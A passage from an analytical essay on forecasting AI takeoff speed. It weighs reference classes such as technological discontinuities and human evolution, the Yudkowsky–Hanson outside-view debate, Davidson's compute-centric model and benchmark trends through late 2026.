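Both figures are probably too high for technology as a whole, because the researchers went looking for jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 12 of the 50 had a big jump. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8 percent, over a technology's whole history. For AI, he used his own judgement to raise this to about 30 percent, and he put the chance of a jump in any given year at 2 percent if AI is a technology that jumps. Together these imply about a 10 percent chance of a jump over 20 years.

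A member of the AI Impacts team replied that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are broad, while others, such as condoms, are narrow. A broad category contains many technologies, so it is more likely to have a jump somewhere. Before using the base rate, then, a forecaster has to decide whether AI is one technology or a field of many.

The choice of measure matters even more. Of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a jump of at least a century, compared with none of the six that tracked a product's overall performance. AI's general usefulness is more like overall performance, which suggests smooth progress, but six trends is a very small sample. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump of even ten years, though the record for image recognition covered only about three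 years.

Some of the jumps also have an explanation that could apply to AI. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far without stopping. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. Smooth progress in speed and range had produced a sudden jump in crossing times. An AI system might similarly improve for years and then suddenly take over a job once it is reliable enough to work alone. AI Impacts doubts that this will make AI exceptional, because new kinds of technology often replace old ones, usually without a large jump.

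### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls arguments over which class to use "reference class tennis". If one AI system suddenly improves itself far beyond the rest, he says, people will conclude that AI was like the origin of life and unlike the invention of farming. If the whole economy speeds up instead, they will conclude the opposite. If nothing happens, they will say it was like a failed prophecy. The class that matches the outcome will seem right afterwards, but this doesn't help anyone choose a class beforehand.

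He criticizes a popular rule about the *outside view*, which means predicting from a record of similar cases while ignoring the details of the case at hand. The *inside view* means predicting from those details. Experiments show that the outside view can work better. In one, people who described exactly how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished one day early, as they said they had with similar work.

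Yudkowsky accepts these results but argues that they support the outside view only when there are many past cases with similar causes, and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing many. A student's next essay meets these conditions, but he thinks self-improving AI does not.

The similarity requirement is a good one, but a varied class meets it more easily. Hanson measures his modes by brain size, then population, then output, and an economy run by machines may be no more different from ours than a farming village was from the evolution of fish brains. His class could therefore meet the requirement because it is varied, even though varied cases are usually a poorer guide than uniform ones. A greater weakness is that the class contains only three speed-ups.

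Yudkowsky's objection about causes is harder to answer. Computing power has doubled at a steady rate for decades, but human engineers produced that trend, and their thinking speed presumably affects its pace. He sees no reason to expect the same doubling time if the engineers are machines that think a million times faster. The same worry applies to farming and industry, since similar human brains drove both. It applies less to the start of Hanson's series, where humans were a new kind of thinker.

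Hanson had already defended broad comparisons on a mailing list in 2005. He argued that past cases don't need to be nearly identical. One could collect predictions of events that people had described as unlike anything before, and count how often the events happened. Multiple regression, which estimates how much each feature of a case affects the result, could then be used to allow for differences between the cases. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that Hanson must have had a good idea what this class of predictions would show when he chose it. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He trusted a class only if it was obvious from the start, like a student's earlier essays.

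In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued in terms of *abstractions*, descriptions that leave out some details to bring out others. A hammer and a mask, for example, may be similar as wall decorations but not as items in a toolkit. AI will differ from farming in countless ways, but for Hanson only the differences that affect growth mattered. To judge those, he relied on concepts that thousands of economists had tested over decades. Yudkowsky answered that choosing which features matter already requires a theory of what causes what, so the choice of reference class contains a hidden inside view.

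Yudkowsky is right about that, but the same point applies to his own comparison with the origin of life. That comparison rests on his theory of optimisation, which, as Hanson complained, few other people had adopted or tested. Hanson was also less dogmatic than Yudkowsky's criticism suggests. He put the chance that his series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half, and in the abstract for the final version of the growth paper he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode. He denied ever meaning to end the discussion.

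Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts survey, thinks the term "outside view" has become a problem. It originally meant finding how often something happened in similar cases. He has since heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. The experiments tested only the original method, but people trust the others more because they share its name. Kokotajlo doesn't object to reference classes and often finds the other methods useful, but he wants people to drop the term and say which method they are using. In those terms, AI Impacts' survey is reference class forecasting, though on a biased sample, Hanson's forecast is closer to extending a trend, and Yudkowsky's comparison with the origin of life is an analogy.

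### Letting the classes inform one another

Statisticians can use several classes at once by fitting a *hierarchical model*, in which each class has its own typical value and these values vary around an overall average. Data from every class help to estimate that average. The model then moves the estimate for each class towards the average, which is called *shrinkage*, and moves it furthest where the data are poorest. A restaurant whose only review gives it five stars is probably good, but a sensible diner expects its true rating to be somewhere between five stars and the average for restaurants in town.

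Comparing the classes requires a common scale, and one possible scale is how many times faster growth became. Transitions between Hanson's modes made growth 140 to 250 times faster. Among the AI Impacts trends whose growth rate changed sharply, book production grew 2.4 times faster after the printing press, the record temperature for superconductors rose 14 times faster after a discovery in 1987, and land speed records rose 91 times faster around the arrival of jet-powered cars.

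Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average speed-up across all classes is 10 times, and that the origin of human intelligence looks like a speed-up of 1,000 times. It is easiest to count in factors of ten, which makes the average 1 and the human case 3. Let σ be the uncertainty of the single case. It includes both errors of measurement and the possibility that another origin of intelligence would have gone differently. Hanson's figure for the human speed-up is only 150, and other measures would give other answers, so σ is set at 1, or a factor of ten. Let τ be the standard deviation between the typical values of different classes. The weight on the single case is then:

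*w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

and the estimate for its class is:

average + *w* × (single case − average)

If τ is also 1, the weight is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, or a 100-fold speed-up.

| Typical difference between classes | τ | Weight on the human case | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 times | 1/3 | 0.1 | 16 times |
| 10 times | 1 | 0.5 | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 0.9 | 630 times |

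If classes hardly differ, an extreme single case is probably a fluke or a bad measurement, and the other classes are a better guide to its class. If classes differ enormously, the others provide little information about that class, and the single case is nearly all the evidence available.

These estimates are for origins of general intelligence, so they apply to AI only if AI belongs in that class. If AI is in a class of its own, the best estimate returns to the average of 10 times, with τ as the uncertainty around it. When τ is large, a forecaster who regards AI as a second origin of general intelligence should therefore rely heavily on the human case, while one who regards it as something new should give the human case almost no weight and be very uncertain about what to expect.

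So the weight depends on τ, the variation between classes, which we can't estimate from a single case. If the overall average is unknown, and every value for it is equally plausible beforehand, a result of 3 is equally probable under every value of τ. Even if we knew that the average was 1, the result would fit a τ of 1 and a τ of 3 almost equally well, and would fit a τ of 1/3 only about 1.7 times worse.

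Other classes provide some evidence about τ, but not much when there are so few. Suppose we knew the typical values of four other classes exactly, and their standard deviation was 1. If such values follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for τ runs from about 0.6 to 3.7, which puts the weight on the human case between 0.24 and 0.93.

A forecaster also has to choose the classes. She could treat technology as one class, or separate product features from overall performance, and each choice would give a different τ. She could follow Hanson's suggestion and use regression to let the expected speed-up depend on features of each case, such as whether the new process thinks faster than the old one. That would make the disagreement explicit, but with a handful of transitions and many possible features, she would still have to judge which similarities matter.

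## How much weight the case keeps beside direct evidence from AI

Forecasters compared AI with apes, farming and the pyramids partly because AI's own record was short. Only two of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' survey were about AI. Since then, researchers have scored well over a hundred general-purpose AI systems on common scales, with results going back to 2022. Because this evidence comes from AI itself, forecasters don't have to decide how far to shrink it towards the average of other classes. It isn't obvious what human origins can still add.

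### What people still use the case for

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the case should not change takeoff forecasts at all. He rejects an argument that compares AI training to evolution and the trained AI to people. On that argument, evolution built brains that then gained abilities much faster than evolution could add them, so training might also produce a system whose abilities suddenly exceed those it got directly from training. Christiano makes a weaker claim, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that evolution doesn't tell us much about whether intelligence usually changes continuously.

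Another option is to treat human intelligence only as an existence proof. Open Philanthropy used it roughly this way in a 2020 study by Joe Carlsmith, which was about when AI will match people rather than how fast takeoff will be. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. At that speed, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives about the same figure for training GPT-4, a 2023 model that could do few human jobs. So the brain may show how much computation is enough for a well-designed learner, but developers still have to find the design.

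Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the case the most weight. In Alexander's account of their view, many new abilities suddenly became possible somewhere between apes and humans. If AI has a similar threshold, trends before it may be of little use for predicting what happens after it, and human origins are the only known example of crossing one.

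### Brain size in Davidson's model

Some forecasters have quantified the case. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures AI development by *effective compute*, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so the same computation counts double if algorithms become twice as efficient. His best guess is that developers need 10,000 times more effective compute for AI that could do all cognitive tasks than for AI that could do 20 percent of them, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

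| Evidence Davidson used | Size of the gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| Likely training needs of human-level AI, and the limits of AI in 2023 | Less than about a billion times |
| How AI abilities had grown with training compute | About 100,000 times |
| How human and animal abilities vary with brain size | About 100 times |
| Practical difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
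| Possibility that some tasks need training on much longer problems | More than 100,000 times |

The brain-size estimate starts from data suggesting that people whose brains have 10 percent more computing power score about 5 IQ points higher. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain ten times as powerful and add about 120 points. Davidson thinks that would be enough to get from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, though he admits to "extrapolating heroically". An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times more training compute, which is how he gets a gap of 100 times. He says a similar argument can be made from chimpanzees and humans. By the same rule, the fourfold difference in their brain size corresponds to only 16 times more training compute.

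This choice greatly affects the forecast. If AI doesn't help with its own development, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years in Davidson's simple model, while a 100-fold gap takes only two or three. In his full model, where AI speeds up research and the economy, the crossing takes about five years with his best guesses. When he varied the inputs over 10,000 simulations, the median was about three years.

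AI has different strengths from people, so he didn't adopt the brain-size figure. A system that is very bad at some tasks may still automate many others, so partial automation can come long before full automation. But the biological evidence did lower his estimate, because he thought a gap much larger than 100,000-fold was hard to reconcile with how ability varies with brain size in humans and chimpanzees.

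Davidson uses the case differently from Yudkowsky. He treats ability as rising smoothly with brain size and asks how steep the rise is. He had to judge the chance of a jump separately, and he gave about a 6 percent chance to a jump around the human range worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

He also considered a version of the ape argument designed to avoid Christiano's objection. In this version, evolution had been selecting for speed all along. It produced cheetahs and falcons, and then, by a freak coincidence, slow-moving humans who invented cars and rockets, which would be a sudden leap in the trait it was selecting for. In comments that Alexander quotes, Davidson says he would be only two or three times as likely to see evidence like this if AI is heading for a sudden new technique than if it is not. Nobody has watched evolution select for speed in this way, it would be "just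 one example" if they had, and evolution differs from AI research in important ways. A likelihood ratio between 2 and 3 raises a probability of 5 percent to between 10 and 14 percent. That ratio is also the most that the limit on the update allows for someone who had given Christiano's story a probability of between a third and a half.

### What newer forecasts use

Davidson had already replaced part of the hominid evidence with data on AI research. Yudkowsky used brains to estimate the returns on cognitive investment, and Davidson presents his own model as a quantitative version of that argument. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had doubled the efficiency of algorithms about 1.25 times. If AI systems did all the research, and more efficient software let developers run proportionally more of them, any figure above 1 would make each doubling of efficiency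 come sooner than the last. Something else, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, could still hold the work back. Davidson calls the spending data shaky, but they come from the process he wants to forecast.

Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 rely even more on AI's own record. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, partly bases its date for superhuman AI programmers on the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. Its takeoff forecast then estimates how much each more capable system would speed up AI research. The research group METR tracks task length with the *time horizon*, the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. The forecast *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again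 in 2026 or 2027, but still gives a median of three years until human-level AI. The research group Epoch AI has extended trends in computing power, electricity and data to 2030 in a report for Google DeepMind.

Measured trends can't establish what will happen when AI systems take over AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict years of progress in a few months then. The figures behind such predictions come mostly from research done by people. Relying on them replaces the guess that AI will resemble hominids with a guess that research by machines will resemble research by people. The second guess is easier to check, and researchers can keep checking it as machines do more of the work.

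### How smooth AI's record has been

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many standard tests, or *benchmarks*, into one score. Epoch finds that the record score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

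A straight line through the record scores up to June 2026 would reach about 168 by November 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that day, scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11. That put it about five months ahead of the trend. By AI Impacts' standard, even a moderate discontinuity must be at least ten years ahead of the trend, so this score was not one.

But the ten-year standard is too coarse for a field moving this fast. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. An overnight jump from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2 would have been 48 points, or about three and a half years of progress at the recent rate. Hardly anyone would call that gradual, but it would fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold.

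The clearest break in the record came with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on four measures of ability, then checks how well each predicts the later ones. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it's still unclear exactly how progress sped up.

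Reasoning models started with a small advantage on the Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two, scored about 4 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, which is about eight months of progress at their rate. Before reasoning models appeared, AI Impacts wrote that it would expect more jumps if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial one on a measure people had already been working to improve. An eight-month lead is a weak candidate for such a jump. The change in the rate of progress matters more for takeoff, which can be fast without any jump.

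A single company's record can look much more abrupt. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own estimates of the index. The company's rate of progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year counting from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but only from 15.5 to 28.8 counting from the model before it. The difference comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which gained about 8 points in two months and scored about 161. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 on Epoch's index a month earlier. If the two sets of scores are comparable, much of Anthropic's gain brought it level with OpenAI, and the new model was only about two months' progress ahead of the existing record. Todd reviewed the same period in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell.

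### Why the choice of measure matters

Other measures give a very different impression of 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test whose environments people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

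A rise like that doesn't have to come from a jump in ability. Suppose a model's odds of solving a task start at 1 to 150 and grow steadily, by a factor of 4.5 every two months. Its score over eight months would then be:

0.7% → 3% → 12% → 38% → 73%

The odds grow at a constant rate, but the score hardly moves at first and then rises sharply. Epoch uses a formula with this shape to turn raw test results into estimates of ability. With only a starting score and a score eight months later, we can't tell steady growth from a leap. The set-up matters too, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent when tested with software adapted for OpenAI's models.

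OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers nearly the same months with a measure closer to what takeoff forecasters care about. The company gave its AI agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By its estimate, the agents completed 23 percent unaided in March and 46 percent in October. Their odds of success rose about threefold, while the best OpenAI model's odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than 200-fold. The October success rate also varied by type of research task, from 25 percent for writing code that serves models to 79 percent for monitoring training runs.

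An index can also hide differences in usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch's staff had done. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade on this work was 17 points lower.

Christiano's argument predicts smooth progress only in what developers are optimising, which gives a reason to expect different measures to disagree. Epoch's results fit this only partly. The measures do disagree, but so far the breaks in trend have come where developers were trying hardest. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, which companies have deliberately trained their models to do. Progress continued in a single straight line on the fourth, which tests models on machine-learning problems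 with only five attempts and no outside tools, a situation that training has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of results on the fourth measure from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

### What a smooth record is worth

Smooth progress counts against a jump, and a simple example shows how much. Suppose the path to human-level AI is ten units long, and a jump, if there is one, is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Someone begins with even odds on a jump. AI then covers six units without one. If the path has no jump, this was certain to happen. If it does have one, there was a 40 percent chance that it would be in the last four units. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so her probability of a jump falls to:

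0.4 / (1 + 0.4) = 29%

| Units covered without a jump | Probability of a jump ahead | Probability of a jump in the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 6% |
| 6 | 29% | 7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

The last column moves in the opposite direction. Each smooth unit rules out one place where the jump could have been, which makes each remaining place more likely. As smooth progress continues, someone planning for the whole path should worry less, but someone planning for the next step should worry slightly more.

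A person who starts with a 10 percent probability of a jump and gives the ape argument a likelihood ratio of 2.5, in the middle of Davidson's range, moves to 22 percent. The six smooth units in the record of AI so far then multiply her odds by 0.4 and bring her back to 10 percent, so on these numbers the AI evidence is just strong enough to cancel the ape argument.

### A jump beyond the observed range

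That result depends on the jump being equally likely anywhere on the path. MIRI expects the jump at the point where a system becomes general in the way that people are. Suppose the person who moved to 22 percent because of the human case was sure from the start that any jump would be in the last unit. The first six units would then be smooth whether or not there is a jump, so they are no evidence either way, and she stays at 22 percent. If she had instead put half of the jump's probability in the last unit and spread the other half evenly over the path, the likelihood ratio would be 0.7, and she would fall to about 16 percent.

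The best argument for continuing to use the human case is that the important change may happen near general intelligence. A long record of weaker systems can't rule that out, however smooth the record is. A biologist who had measured the abilities of monkeys and apes for 20 million years might have found nothing to suggest that their descendants would develop nuclear power.

But human origins don't show where the corresponding point is for AI. If it lies in the gap between what chimpanzees and people can do, AI seems to have crossed much of that gap already. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The business scholar Ethan Mollick, according to Mowshowitz, calls the model "almost" general intelligence, or "jagged AGI".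 Models reached this level with no single jump on the Capabilities Index larger than several months' worth of progress.

Yudkowsky could reply that these systems still lack something that people have, and Hong's results show that they fall short on ordinary work. That would put the border further ahead, where the smooth record can't count against it. But only someone who had already put the border there can make this reply without revising her view. A person who once thought the jump might well come when AI learned to write essays or prove theorems has to give up the probability she placed there, and she can't move all of it to the next milestone.

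Even if AI progressed smoothly to human level, takeoff would remain uncertain, because it begins at that level, where the hominid record stops. The closest measurement to capabilities beyond human level is how much AI research AI systems can do unaided. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.
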